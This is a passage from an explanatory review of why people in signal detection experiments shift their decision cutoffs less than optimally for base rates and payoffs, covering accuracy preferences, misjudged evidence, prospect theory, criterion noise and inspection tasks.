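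But this defence of people's cutoffs makes a prediction of its own. If a correct answer is worth v extra points to someone, whatever the experimenter pays for it, then the real stakes are 3 + v and 1 + v, and the best cutoff for that person is at

$$\beta = \frac{3+v}{1+v}$$

Someone for whom being right is worth one point should use a beta of 2. The formula doesn't contain d', so the same person should use the same beta in hard and easy tasks. But the Texas observers' median betas were 1.42 in the hard version and 2.27 in the easy one, which imply that being right was worth 3.8 cents to them in the hard version and 0.6 cents in the easy one. It isn't clear why anyone would give up six times as much money to avoid mistakes in a task where mistakes are more excusable.

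If observers put a fixed value on being right, that value should also matter much less when the payoffs are six times as large. The 2003 sessions with ordinary feedback and no losses allow a rough check. In the easy task, the average cutoff was 0.24 with normal payoffs. The sixfold payoffs should have moved it to about 0.42, but it only reached 0.26. In the hard task, it should have moved from 0.11 to 0.42, but it reached 0.22.

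So people don't seem to put a steady price on being right. They may instead treat points and correct answers as two scores in the same game and try to do reasonably well on both, without asking what one is worth in terms of the other. That would explain why raising the stakes made so little difference. It also makes w look more like a habit than a considered preference, as does the fact that the experimenters could lower it by changing what the screen compared people with. (A defender could reply that people given ordinary feedback had some reason to think that a perfect score was possible, and that the new feedback corrected them.)

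Hume's rats came close to the optimum for base rates but fell short of it for rewards. COBRA predicts this pattern for people, but rats presumably don't value accuracy for its own sake, so the result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on a wish to be right. Perhaps a reward three times as large isn't three times as attractive to a rat, and the same may be true of people.

It also matters whether the choice harms anyone else. A volunteer who would rather be right than earn a few more cents harms nobody, and calling this an error seems harsh. The Texas experimenters gave the example of a doctor looking for tumours on X-rays, who will save more lives by accepting more false alarms, even though this means more wrong diagnoses overall. A doctor who diagnoses fewer tumours in order to be right more often will also miss more of the real ones.

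## Do people misjudge the evidence, the odds or the value of the money?

People might also try to set the best cutoff but miss it because they start from the wrong figures. They may overestimate how good the evidence is, treat odds of 3:1 as closer to even, or feel that three cents are worth less than three times as much as one. Any of these mistakes would leave the cutoff too close to neutral. Each explanation has some support, but none easily explains why people keep giving both answers when the evidence is almost useless.

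One formula covers all three. Suppose someone multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by *a*, the logarithm of the base-rate odds by *b* and the logarithm of the payoff ratio by *g*. Their cutoff will then be

$$c = \frac{b\,\ln\frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})} + g\,\ln(\text{payoff ratio})}{a\,d'}$$

For an ideal observer, the weights on the evidence (*a*), the odds (*b*) and the payoffs (*g*) are all 1. A person's share of the optimal shift is *b*/*a* when payoffs are equal and *g*/*a* when base rates are equal. The cutoff therefore shows only the weight on the odds or payoffs relative to the weight on the evidence. For example, someone who gives the evidence twice the ideal weight ends up with the same cutoff as someone who gives the odds half the ideal weight.

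### Overrating the evidence

Michael Kubovy proposed in 1977 that people overrate the evidence. *A reply to Dusoir* (Kubovy, 1978) explains how this could happen by describing an observer whose only fault is to underestimate the tails of the two bell curves for noise and signal. This observer thinks that noise almost never produces strong evidence, so strong evidence seems even stronger than it is. If noise is three times as common as signal, the observer rightly requires a likelihood ratio of 3 before reporting a signal, but thinks the ratio has reached 3 when it is still lower.

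Suppose the true d' is 1, but the observer thinks the peaks are twice as far apart as they are and so takes d' to be 2. If the optimal beta is 3, the observer will put the cutoff at 0.55 instead of 1.10. Underestimating the width of the curves affects the cutoff more. An observer who gets the peaks right but thinks the curves are half as wide as they are will also take d' to be 2, but will put the cutoff at 0.27, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio depends on the square of the width. Thinking the curves are 30% narrower than they are is enough to halve the shift.

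Kubovy's evidence came from twelve people who practised a signal detection task with numbers as stimuli and a d' of 1. They then estimated the probability that a given number came from one category or the other. They overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low ones. If they set their cutoffs using the same beliefs, *a* was above 1.

On alternate trials, however, participants saw a suggested answer before giving their own. In *Kubovy on "A possible basis for conservatism in signal detection"*, Dusoir (1978) calculated that these suggestions tended to be too close to 50%, and wondered whether people had reacted by going too far the other way on the next trial. Kubovy replied that people had mostly moved towards the suggestions. For the median person, 69% of the shifts were in that direction, which makes a delayed reaction against the suggestions unlikely.

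Dusoir also doubted that the percentages people report are the ones they use to choose an answer. Xue (2024) gives some grounds for that doubt. In three experiments on confidence, models in which people placed cutoffs directly on the sensory evidence did much better than models in which they calculated the probability that they were right. The same doubt applies to the 2026 online experiment, where people claimed to be at least 75% sure when the evidence was too weak to justify it.

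A more serious problem is that *a* is the same whether the odds or the payoffs change, so overrating the evidence should produce the same shortfall for both. Kubovy accepted that the idea would be in doubt if the two shortfalls differed in one person tested on both at about the same time. Of the three observers who supplied the data in 1978, one fell further short for base rates, one fell further short for payoffs, and one showed no difference. The Texas experiment later found a clear difference. In its hard version, an *a* of 1.25 would explain the 80% share for base rates, but it would take an *a* of 3.1 to explain the 32% share for payoffs.

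The experimenter can also be wrong about the curves. In a 1991 paper, Laurence Maloney and Ewart Thomas examined how assumptions about the curves' shape affect observed conservatism. The usual formulas for d' and beta assume normal curves. Suppose the evidence follows two logistic curves, which resemble normal curves but have heavier tails, and that a neutral cutoff gives the familiar 69% hits and 31% false alarms. An observer who sets the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of exactly 3 will have a hit rate of 28% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The usual formulas convert these rates to a beta of 2.4, so a perfect observer would appear to have made only 81% of the optimal shift.

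That nearly matches the Texas figure for base rates, but probably by coincidence. The Texas dots followed normal curves, and the observers were nearly as accurate as the task allowed, so perception can't have changed the curves much. A wrong assumption about the curves also wouldn't explain why people did so much worse with payoffs.

### Almost worthless evidence

If people overrate evidence, the error should be easiest to detect when the evidence is nearly useless. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, created such evidence by using computer-generated people who looked so alike that hardly anyone could remember which ones they had seen. In the first experiment, 112 students studied 70 of these figures for two seconds each and then tried to pick them out from new ones. They called 51% of the old figures and 46% of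 the new ones "old", for a d' of 0.13.

Each student did two tasks. In one, old figures made up either 70% or 30% of a block, and students were told to give the more common answer when unsure. In the other, students imagined a security patrol in which the old figures were "suspicious" people. On some patrols the guards would only stop and question suspects, so students were told not to miss any. On others the guards would hunt suspects down and probably injure them, so students were told not to accuse anyone innocent.

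When 70% of the items are of one kind and d' is 0.13, the best cutoff is more than six standard deviations from neutral, which in practice means always giving the more common answer and being right on 70% of trials. In the blocks with 30% old figures, the students' average cutoff was only 0.27 without feedback and 0.69 with it, which implies that they were right on about 57% and 61% of trials.

Half the students got feedback after every answer. Whenever they made the kind of error they were supposed to avoid, they saw a red "Wrong!" and a reminder of the rule. Their average rates for these errors still didn't fall below 25%. On patrols where they were supposed to catch every suspect, feedback raised the miss rate by about ten percentage points. Kantner and colleagues thought the feedback had taught students to expect innocent people, because only 30% of the figures were suspects. In a second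 experiment, where half the figures were suspects, feedback reduced misses.

The second experiment, with 234 students, also added money. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a critical error lost 20 cents, and the other kind of error cost nothing, which makes a payoff ratio of 3:1. Two groups did each task with feedback and two without, so the table gives ranges:

| | Critical false alarms, no feedback | With feedback | Critical misses, no feedback | With feedback |
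|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or 30% old figures | 33–36% | 21–24% | 29–36% | 18–20% |
| Security patrol | 34–41% | 35% | 31–32% | 22–25% |
| Money | 32–33% | 19–24% | 28–29% | 19–20% |

Students did no better with payoffs than with base rates. When false alarms were the more expensive error, students earned about 2 cents a trial without feedback and 3 cents with it, judging by their error rates. Saying "new" every time would have earned them 5 cents a trial. Kantner and colleagues doubted that many students would have given up that much just to avoid the monotony of pressing one key.

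They concluded that people would rather try to work out the answer, however bad the evidence, than follow a rule that ignores it. Green and Swets had suggested something similar in 1966. Volunteers know that the experimenter is interested in their senses, so they may feel irresponsible giving answers they could have given without listening.

This is a different error from the one Kubovy described. To reach a cutoff of 0.69 by misjudging the evidence alone, students would have had to think that d' was about 1.2 when it was about 0.1. It is hard to believe that they overrated their memory that much while repeatedly seeing on the screen that they were wrong.

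A third experiment removed all the evidence. In one of their two patrols, 91 students learned that their equipment had broken down, so they would have to identify suspects without having studied any. They were warned that sex, skin colour, clothing, posture and facial expression revealed nothing. Even so, critical false alarms were at least 24% and critical misses at least 32%. Some students admitted afterwards that they had judged people by their appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

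Having no memories to consult helped some students. Sixteen completely avoided at least one kind of critical error on this patrol, compared with two on the ordinary one. But the average shift was larger only among students who had already done an ordinary patrol, for whom it roughly tripled. Students who did this patrol first, without having studied anyone, shifted about as little as they did later with memories to consult. Overreliance on memory can't explain why they mixed their answers before they had any relevant memories.

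### Distorted odds and money

The odds and payoffs can also look smaller to people than they are. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, includes a distortion of each. In the version that Ackermann and Landy used, a person treats a probability p as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

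and an amount of money V as if it were worth

$$u(V) = V^{\alpha}$$

When γ is below 1, people usually give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With a γ of 0.5, 10% counts as 20% and 90% counts as 59%. When α is below 1, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before (diminishing utility). *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) proposes that people distort probabilities because the brain stores them imprecisely and combines the imprecise record with its expectations to get a best estimate.

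Dividing w(p) by w(1 − p) gives the odds raised to the power γ, so *b* equals γ if people distort the base rate in this way. If errors earn nothing, *g* equals α. Ackermann and Landy took γ = 0.5 and α = 0.65 as reasonable values from earlier research. With these values, a 3:1 base rate acts like 1.7:1 and a 3:1 payoff like 2:1, so people would make 50% of the optimal shift for base rates and 65% for payoffs.

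These shares are low enough to explain much of the shortfall, but they imply that people should do better with payoffs, and most experiments find that they do better with base rates. One exception, from the same laboratory, is Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy's *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*. Six observers said which of two noisy patches contained a striped target, with base rates and payoffs that called for nearly the same shifts. Their betas were closer to optimal for payoffs. But the ratios were mild, at most about 1.8:1, and errors lost points, so this experiment differed from the Texas one in more than one way.

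The prediction also depends on which probability people distort. If they combine the base rate with the evidence correctly and distort only the result, base rates cause no shortfall. With equal payoffs, the best cutoff is where signal and noise are equally likely, and the distortion leaves equal probabilities equal. A 3:1 payoff would then make people shift too far, to about 130% of the optimal shift with the same values.

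Diminishing utility explains why multiplying every payoff by six had little effect on the Texas observers. The ratio of the payoffs' subjective values stays the same because 6^α cancels. But diminishing utility also predicts that people will make the same share of the optimal shift in hard and easy tasks, and the share the Texas observers made in response to payoffs was more than twice as large in the easy version.

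If people dislike losses more than they like gains, the payoff ratio they act on could shrink further. In the Texas payoffs, a correct answer earned two points on one kind of trial and zero on the other, and an error lost one point on either. For someone who counts a loss double, the stakes are four points on the first kind and two on the second, so a 3:1 ratio becomes 2:1. That would cut the shift by more than a third, but introducing losses made no difference in the easy task and little in the hard one.

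Lütkenherm, Locke and Robinson (2024), in *Reward Sensitivity and Noise Contribute to Negative Affective Bias*, looked for a link between each person's gambles and their conservatism. The 148 participants learned to give one answer for lines tilted left and another for lines tilted right. They also learned that one of these answers was worth an imaginary £4 and the other £1. The experiment then added horizontal lines, which the computer assigned to either category at random. The best policy was to give the £4 answer for every horizontal line, but the median participant gave it for only 55% of them.

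In the gambling task, participants' average exponent for money was 0.68, which would make £4 feel 2.6 times as valuable as £1. That is still good reason to choose the £4 answer whenever the line gives no clue. The exponent also did not predict who chose the £4 answer less often, but this is weak evidence because most people's gambles looked close to random. People who responded less to rewards in a separate learning task did choose the £4 answer less often.

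Underestimating the odds or undervaluing the money weakens people's preference for one answer, but this changes their answers only if they have evidence to weigh against that preference. Without evidence, they should give the same answer every time, even if they think the odds are only 1.1:1. Such misjudgments therefore can't explain why Kantner's students split their answers. They also can't fully explain the results with the horizontal lines, unless participants thought they could see a tilt.

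### Predicting cutoffs from gambles

*Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* reports a more direct test. Before the detection task, each volunteer made 400 choices between two gambles. One gamble offered a 10% to 40% chance of $50. The other offered a smaller prize with the remaining probability, so the alternative to a 10% chance of $50 was a 90% chance of the smaller prize. At the end, the computer played out one of the gambles the volunteer had chosen.

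According to the model, someone prefers the likelier prize, V, when

$$V > \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma/\alpha}\frac{\$50}{\delta}$$

where p is the chance of winning the $50 and δ allows for a tendency to exaggerate the prize that changed from trial to trial. If γ is 0.5, α is 0.65 and δ is 1, a 10% chance of $50 is as attractive as a 90% chance of $9.22. Someone who went by average winnings would settle for $5.56.

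Ackermann and Landy used each person's fitted values to calculate the cutoff that would seem best to that person in the detection task. People's actual cutoffs were not close to the calculated ones. If the fitted values were right, people weren't simply making the best choice from distorted inputs.

A better predictor of people's cutoffs was the slope of their subjective gain at the neutral cutoff, or how fast that gain rose as they began to move away from neutral. The slope of their real expected gain also predicted their cutoffs, but less well overall. Ackermann and Landy concluded that people start at neutral and move further when they would gain more from the first step. These people would use the steepness of the curve at neutral to decide how far to move, whereas the hill climbers described earlier stop when the curve becomes flat.

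Without distortion, the slope at the neutral cutoff is

$$\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)\bigl[P(\text{noise})\,S_{\text{noise}} - P(\text{signal})\,S_{\text{signal}}\bigr]$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and each S is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. This helps to explain why people do worse with weak evidence. When d' falls from 1 to 0.5, the optimal cutoff moves twice as far from neutral, but the slope increases by only 10%. In the Texas experiment, if people moved in proportion to the slope, their share of the optimal shift would be 1.4 times as large in the easy version as in the hard one. It was 1.2 times as large for base rates and 2.3 times for payoffs.

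The rule does not easily explain what people do when the stakes change. Multiplying the payoffs by six makes the slope six times as steep, or about three times as steep after allowing for diminishing utility, but the Texas observers barely shifted their criteria. The rule could still hold if people judge the slope relative to the total at stake, but it would then be less simple.

The gambles also have a weakness, because γ and α appear only as a ratio in the equation for people's choices. Doubling both would leave every predicted choice the same, so the choices alone can't show whether someone distorts both probabilities and money heavily or hardly at all. But if people distort the base rate directly, the best cutoff for a 3:1 base rate depends on γ alone. Poor estimates of γ and α may therefore explain some of the gap between people's cutoffs and their subjective optimum, and the advantage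 of the subjective slope depends on the same estimates.

Better estimates of the evidence, the odds and the value of the money wouldn't fully correct people's conservatism. If misjudging these were the only cause, people should be equally conservative whether they choose an answer or set the boundary themselves, but Norton and colleagues found them more conservative when choosing an answer.

### The poker-chip problem

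Experiments on belief revision seem to show the opposite of what Kubovy found. In a typical experiment, one bag holds mostly red poker chips and another holds mostly blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws some chips from it, and participants estimate the probability that it is the mostly red bag. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually changed their estimates less than Bayes's theorem requires. This corresponds to an *a* below 1, which, as noted earlier, would by itself push the cutoff past the optimum.

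People can still be conservative in both senses, because the cutoff depends on *b*/*a*. Someone who gives the evidence 70% of its proper weight and the base rate 50% will both revise their beliefs too little and make only 71% of the optimal shift. Phillips and Edwards measured how far people moved from their starting probabilities, which gives little information about how much weight people would give those probabilities in a detection task. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022), most research on these two biases doesn't separate the effect of the prior odds from that of the evidence.

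That reconciles the poker-chip results with the cutoffs, but not with the probability estimates in Kubovy's experiment. Both categories were equally common there, so underweighting the base rate can't have made the estimates too extreme.

The strength of the evidence explains part of the difference. Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when each chip was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, followed this further down, giving 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths. People overreacted to weak signals, treating the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong ones. If S is the logarithm of the odds that a signal justifies, people on average treated it as

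$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

People give the evidence the right weight when the signal justifies a probability of 64%, or odds of 1.8:1, and too much weight when it justifies a lower probability. Kantner's results are in the same direction, but those students would have had to overrate their memories more than tenfold.

At 3:1, however, the formula still predicts that people underreact to the evidence. They would treat 3:1 evidence as about 2.6:1 and, at a d' of 1, set their cutoff at 1.34 instead of 1.10. But Kubovy found that people overestimate high probabilities, and the Texas observers shifted their cutoffs too little at exactly these odds, so weak evidence can't be the whole explanation.

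The way people learn what the evidence means may matter more. In the poker-chip task, participants are told what is in each bag and have to work out how strongly a chip favors one bag, whereas Kubovy's participants learned from examples. Extreme numbers are rare, so people who learn from examples see few cases in which an extreme number comes from the less likely category, and they might easily underestimate how often that happens. This would produce the thin tails in Kubovy's explanation, but this account of how they arise is a guess.

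Poker-chip tasks also often involve several pieces of evidence, while a detection trial usually gives one. Outside the laboratory, pieces of evidence often overlap or are unreliable, and people may not know by how much. *The importance of being conservative* (1978) argues that discounting evidence is therefore a sensible habit. Someone with that habit would revise too little in a poker-chip task, where the draws are independent and the experimenter is honest. Overlap can't be the only reason people revise too little, though, because it should matter more as evidence accumulates, and Phillips and Edwards found the same degree of conservatism with more chips.

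Some of the caution may also arise when people turn a belief into a number. Phillips and Edwards's participants came closest to Bayes's theorem when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. If people avoid the ends of a percentage scale, they will seem to underrate the evidence, but their choices need not be worse. That could explain why people who look timid with percentages don't set timid cutoffs. This explanation makes Kubovy's result more puzzling, because his participants also gave numerical probabilities, which were too extreme.

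## Could noise, uncertainty or the choice of benchmark create the shortfall?

The measured shortfall, which the explanations so far have accepted, may overstate people's error. A cutoff that varies from trial to trial looks closer to neutral than it is. People who are still learning a base rate have good reason to shift their cutoff less, and the formula for the optimum may not suit the task. These factors matter somewhat for base rates. In the 2026 online experiment, variation in the cutoff could by itself account for the whole shortfall relative to the announced odds. The same factors explain very little of the shortfall for payoffs, which is much larger.

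### An unsteady cutoff

The standard model puts all the randomness into the evidence and keeps the cutoff fixed. Suppose instead that the cutoff varies around its average, c, with a standard deviation of s, while the evidence has a standard deviation of 1. The observer says "signal" when the evidence exceeds the cutoff, so the answer depends on the difference between them, which has a variance of 1 + s². Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, work out what this does to the hit and false-alarm rates. For curves of equal width, their result is

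$$z(H)=\frac{d'/2-c}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},\qquad z(F)=\frac{-d'/2-c}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

An experimenter who puts these rates into the usual formulas will get values of d' and c that are both too small by a factor of √(1 + s²). The mistake counts twice. The measured cutoff is too close to neutral, and the supposed optimum, ln beta divided by d', is too far out. For an observer whose average cutoff is exactly optimal, the measured share of the optimal shift is therefore

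$$\frac{c/\sqrt{1+s^2}}{c\,\sqrt{1+s^2}}=\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

This is 94% when s is 0.25, 80% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 1.

At least part of the shortfall is real, though. An unsteady cutoff makes the evidence less useful, so an observer who can't steady it should rely more on base rates and payoffs, moving the average cutoff out to 1 + s² times the usual optimum. With a 3:1 payoff, a d' of 1 and an s of 1, the observer earns about 177 points in 120 trials with an average cutoff of 1.10, and about 182 with one of 2.20. An observer who stays at 1.10 is therefore making a mistake by not allowing for their own unsteadiness.

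### How unsteady are people's cutoffs?

Benjamin and colleagues collected several signs that cutoffs vary. People's answers depend on their previous answers even when the trials are unrelated. People also distinguish studied words from new ones better when answering yes or no than when using a four-point scale, and better with four points than with eight. This fits the idea that people must keep each extra boundary in mind. In a line-length task by Bonnel and Miller, the cutoff apparently varied more than the evidence did, which would put s above 1.

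To measure cutoff noise in recognition memory, Benjamin and colleagues had 19 students study 210 words and then judge sets of one, two or four words, which were either all old or all new. Averaging over four words halves the standard deviation of the evidence but leaves any noise in the cutoff unchanged, because the student makes one judgment about the whole set. With a perfectly steady cutoff, sensitivity should have doubled from 0.64 for one word to 1.28 for four, but it rose only to 1.10. A rough calculation from these averages, assuming the old and new curves are equally wide, gives an s of about 0.37. That much noise would make an optimal cutoff appear to have shifted only 88% as far as it should.

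After fitting models to each student's answers, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the noise was not trivial. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed the same data, added a new kind of experiment and found very little noise. Benjamin objected in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that Kellen and colleagues had rejected every model in which the cutoffs stay the same as the sets get larger, and that their method assumed that people rank items without bias. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) replied with further analyses in a paper with the same title as their first. Depending on the model, the same students' answers can thus yield an estimate of moderate noise or almost none.

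### Why noise can't explain the payoff result

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* offers a check that doesn't depend on memory for words. An unsteady cutoff lowers the measured d', and d' did fall when a cue favoured one side. Suppose that this drop came entirely from wobble in the cutoff, and that people placed their average cutoff perfectly. The measured share would then be the square of the lower d' divided by the d' with a neutral cue:

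| Cue | Average drop in d' | Share if noise were the only problem | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, shown before | 0.32 | 67% | 70–76% |
| Odds, shown after | 0.19 | 74% | 74–79% |
| Points, shown before | 0.16 | 83% | 28–34% |
| Points, shown after | 0.11 | 87% | 31–41% |

(The third column is only approximate, because it combines median values of d' with average drops.)

For the announced odds, noise alone would produce a shortfall as large as the one observed. This doesn't prove that noise caused it, since d' could have fallen for other reasons, but it makes the base-rate shortfall look much less mysterious. For points, noise would produce only a small part of the shortfall. To make a perfectly placed cutoff look like a third of the optimal shift, s would have to be about 1.4, which would reduce d' by more than 40%, but d' dropped by less than 10%.

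The experimenters' noise estimates, which were similar in every condition, also suggest that noise was not the main cause. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, in proportion to the cutoff's distance from neutral, so equal estimates mean that cutoffs vary more when they are further from neutral. The odds moved cutoffs further from neutral than the points did. The estimated noise was also higher for odds in three of the four comparisons with points, though never significantly. If noise were the main cause, people should have fallen further short for odds than for points.

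### Does the cutoff move at all?

Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2008), in *Decision criteria do not shift*, argue more radically that base rates do not move the cutoff at all. Suppose signals are rare and an observer rightly uses a strict cutoff. The observer will then say "noise" to some evidence that slightly favours a signal, and should be least confident about those answers. Evidence that leads to a barely confident "noise" should therefore occur on a larger share of signal trials than of noise trials. In an experiment with 9:1 base rates, the ratio of these shares was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if the cutoff had not shifted. Yet people correctly identified the common category more than 30 percentage points more often than the rare one. Balakrishnan and MacDonald prefer models in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough for one answer, and the base rate changes that process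 without moving a cutoff.

Earlier that year, Christoph Weidemann and Shane Mueller had argued that noise could hide the movement. If the boundaries between levels of confidence vary more than the main cutoff, the least confident answers will come from evidence on both sides of neutral, and the ratio can end up near 1. Balakrishnan and MacDonald replied that this requires just the right amount of noise. They also found the same pattern when they measured response time instead of collecting confidence ratings.

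Weidemann and Mueller (2008), in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*, reproduced the response-time pattern using randomly drawn times that differed only in their spread, which was 110 milliseconds for errors and 100 for correct answers. They also pointed to data in which the ratio doesn't settle smoothly at 1. They said less about another objection. Sorting trials by the previous answer should remove some of the noise and so raise d', but d' changed by less than 0.06, in no consistent direction.

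Weidemann and Mueller claimed only that the data are compatible with a moving cutoff, and their simulation supports that claim. On either account, people's hit and false-alarm rates change with the base rate, so the shortfall in their answers remains. But if Balakrishnan and MacDonald are right, the share of the optimal shift that people make summarizes those answers and doesn't measure the position of anything in the observer's head.

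### Reasonable caution while learning

People can misjudge a base rate even when they reason well. Someone who has seen only a few trials should combine them with what they expected beforehand, and even odds are a reasonable starting expectation.

Suppose an observer begins as if they had already seen ten signal trials and ten noise trials. If they learn the true state after every trial, Bayes's theorem gives the probability of noise on the next one as

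$$\hat p=\frac{10+\text{noise trials seen}}{20+\text{all trials seen}}$$

If noise actually occurs on 75% of trials, and the trials so far have been typical, the estimate develops like this:

| Trials seen | Estimated probability of noise | Odds acted on | Share of the optimal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1:1 | 0% |
| 20 | 62.5% | 1.7:1 | 46% |
| 60 | 69% | 2.2:1 | 72% |
| 200 | 73% | 2.7:1 | 89% |
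| 480 | 74% | 2.8:1 | 95% |

With equal payoffs, this observer maximises expected accuracy at every stage, given what they know, but still looks conservative to an experimenter who knows the true base rate. Rahnev and Denison treat such cases as a problem with the method, because people can't use a base rate they haven't had the chance to learn.

The Texas observers had 480 trials with feedback before the experimenters measured their cutoffs. An initial expectation of equal base rates would have to count as much as about 100 trials to leave them at 80% of the optimal shift, as in the hard version. People who had just practised with equal base rates might give it that much weight. But feedback was equally informative about the base rate in both versions, so the same expectation should also have kept them at 80% in the easy version, where they reached 93%.

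Observers can also remain cautious permanently if the base rate may change without warning, because old trials become less informative and there are never enough recent ones to outweigh the initial expectation. Norton and colleagues' observers were in this position, so some of the pull towards 50% in their answers was probably reasonable.

People still fall short when the experimenter announces the odds and leaves them nothing to learn, as Healy and Kubovy's students did even with feedback that confirmed the announcement. Uncertainty explains the shortfall with payoffs even less well. A volunteer can read on the screen that one answer earns three points and the other earns one, whereas a base rate can take hundreds of trials to learn. If uncertainty were the main cause, people would adjust more fully to payoffs than to base rates.

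### Choosing the wrong optimum

The usual formula for the best cutoff assumes that the signal and noise curves are equally wide, but in detection tasks the evidence usually varies more when a signal is present. Benjamin and colleagues report that recognition memory data often imply a signal curve about 1.25 times as wide as the noise curve. If the curves differ by that much and their peaks are one noise standard deviation apart, an observer who follows the likelihood-ratio rule perfectly would appear, under the usual formulas, to make about 120% of the optimal shift when the optimal beta is 3, and 84% when it is one third.

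A wrong assumption about the distributions' widths creates a shortfall in one direction and an overshoot in the other. But the 2026 participants fell short by similar amounts whichever side the cue favoured, and the Texas experimenters gave both categories the same width. Unequal widths therefore can't explain the shortfall in these two experiments, though they may well distort results from ordinary detection tasks, where signal and noise are different kinds of thing.

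Pooling answers from people whose cutoffs differ can also create an apparent shortfall, because the pooled hit and false-alarm rates look like those of one person with an unsteady cutoff. The factor of 1/(1 + s²) applies again, with s now the spread of cutoffs between people. The Texas and 2026 experimenters avoided this problem by estimating each person's cutoff separately, but it may have affected some of the older group results.

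A low d' makes the benchmark unreliable. Suppose two people both have a true d' of 0.5, so that with an optimal beta of 3 their best cutoff is 2.20. If chance makes their measured values 0.3 and 0.7, their calculated optima will be 3.66 and 1.57, which average 2.62. The average optimum is therefore too high even though the average d' is correct, and this makes the average shortfall look larger than it is. The 2026 experimenters used medians and rank-based tests because small values of d' had skewed their calculated optima in this way.

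The experimenters also left out cutoffs that they couldn't calculate because someone's hit or false-alarm rate was exactly 0 or 1. For odds shown before the squares, this left only 176 of 301 people for one side and 170 for the other. People who followed the cue very closely or made few mistakes were more likely to be excluded, so the exclusions probably exaggerated the shortfall. Overall shifts were similar when the experimenters used a standard correction to include these people, which suggests that the exaggeration was modest.

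### Is "suboptimal" a useful label?

Rahnev and Denison reviewed hundreds of departures from optimal perception and argued that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal. They divide a decision into four parts: how the evidence varies, what the observer expects beforehand, how good or bad each outcome is for the observer, and the rule that combines the other three. Experimenters usually assume that the observer has adopted the expectations and values given in the instructions. But a volunteer who feels that reporting an absent tone is a kind of lie has a private reason to set a strict cutoff. Almost any behaviour is optimal if the assumed expectations or values are changed enough. Calling behaviour optimal also doesn't predict what the person will do in the next experiment.

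Rahnev and Denison would instead have researchers build *observer models*, which specify all four parts, compare several versions with the data, and test the best version's assumptions in new experiments. Rahnev and Denison give the example of slow-moving objects, which look even slower at low contrast. One explanation is that the visual system treats slow motion as more likely than fast motion. Calling the illusion optimal and stopping there would have been premature, because later experiments found that fast objects at low contrast can look faster than they are, which counts against that explanation.

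By the same standard, they said the idea that people value accuracy for its own sake was still a "just-so story". That seems a little harsh, since the Texas laboratory's feedback experiments had already tested the idea, though with few people and mixed results.

Talis Bachmann, in a commentary published with the article, doubted that a general observer model is possible because people differ too much, partly for genetic reasons. Bachmann cited experiments in which variants of only a few genes were associated with considerable differences in performance on a visual task. The Texas observers also differed so much that a model of the typical observer would describe some of them badly. This is a good reason to fit models to individuals, which Bachmann also favoured, but not to stop looking for processes that people share.

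A better reason to keep the optimum as a reference point is that, without the formula, we would have no reason to find it odd that people respond so differently to base rates and payoffs. Rahnev and Denison accept that comparison with an optimum is useful within a specific model. They also point out that someone who has the wrong expectations or weighs errors wrongly can lose as much reward as someone with a bad decision rule. This matters most when the errors harm other people. A baggage screener who hates raising false alarms may have a cutoff that suits them perfectly, but they will still let more weapons through.

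## Does the shortfall persist in inspection work and with decision aids?

People who inspect products or work with alarms also adjust their cutoffs too little. Radiologists and baggage screeners become stricter when targets are rare and then miss more of them, but this doesn't show that they shift too much, because rarity is a good reason to be stricter. The misses are worrying because of the harm they do, and a radiologist can shift too little for the base rate and still miss too many cancers.

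### A production line with an adjustable threshold

Researchers have studied the shortfall in work tasks since at least 1969, when Fox and Haslegrave looked at how the chance of a defect affects industrial inspectors. Mobley and Goldstein examined payoffs in the reading of dental X-rays in 1978, Chi and Drury had people inspect microchips, and studies from 2011 and 2017 dealt with military targets and automatic systems that help people identify them. Meyer and Kuchar cite all of these as cases of sluggish beta but don't give the size of the shortfall.

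In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested 72 industrial engineering students on a simulated production line. A sensor measured the raw material for each product and showed a red light if the reading was above a threshold, or green if it was below. The students saw only the light and decided whether to make the product. They set the threshold on a sliding bar and could change it after every ten products. Either 15% or 85% of the products in a batch were faulty. One kind of error lost 120 points and the other 50, so the stakes favoured one answer or the other by 2.4 to 1.

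This task rules out several explanations for the shortfall. The students had no faint signal to judge, they could read the fault rate and the payoffs on the screen, and they chose a threshold directly instead of revealing it through their answers. One group got no further help. A second group saw how often the light would be right about faulty products and about intact ones at each threshold they considered. A third group saw *predictive values*, which are the chance that a product is faulty after a red light and the chance that it is intact after a green one.

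The group averages imply these shares of the optimal shift:

| What the students saw | Response to fault rate | Response to payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate and payoffs only | 27% | 25% |
| Also how often the light is right about faulty and intact products | 34% | 43% |
| Also predictive values | 105% | 10% |

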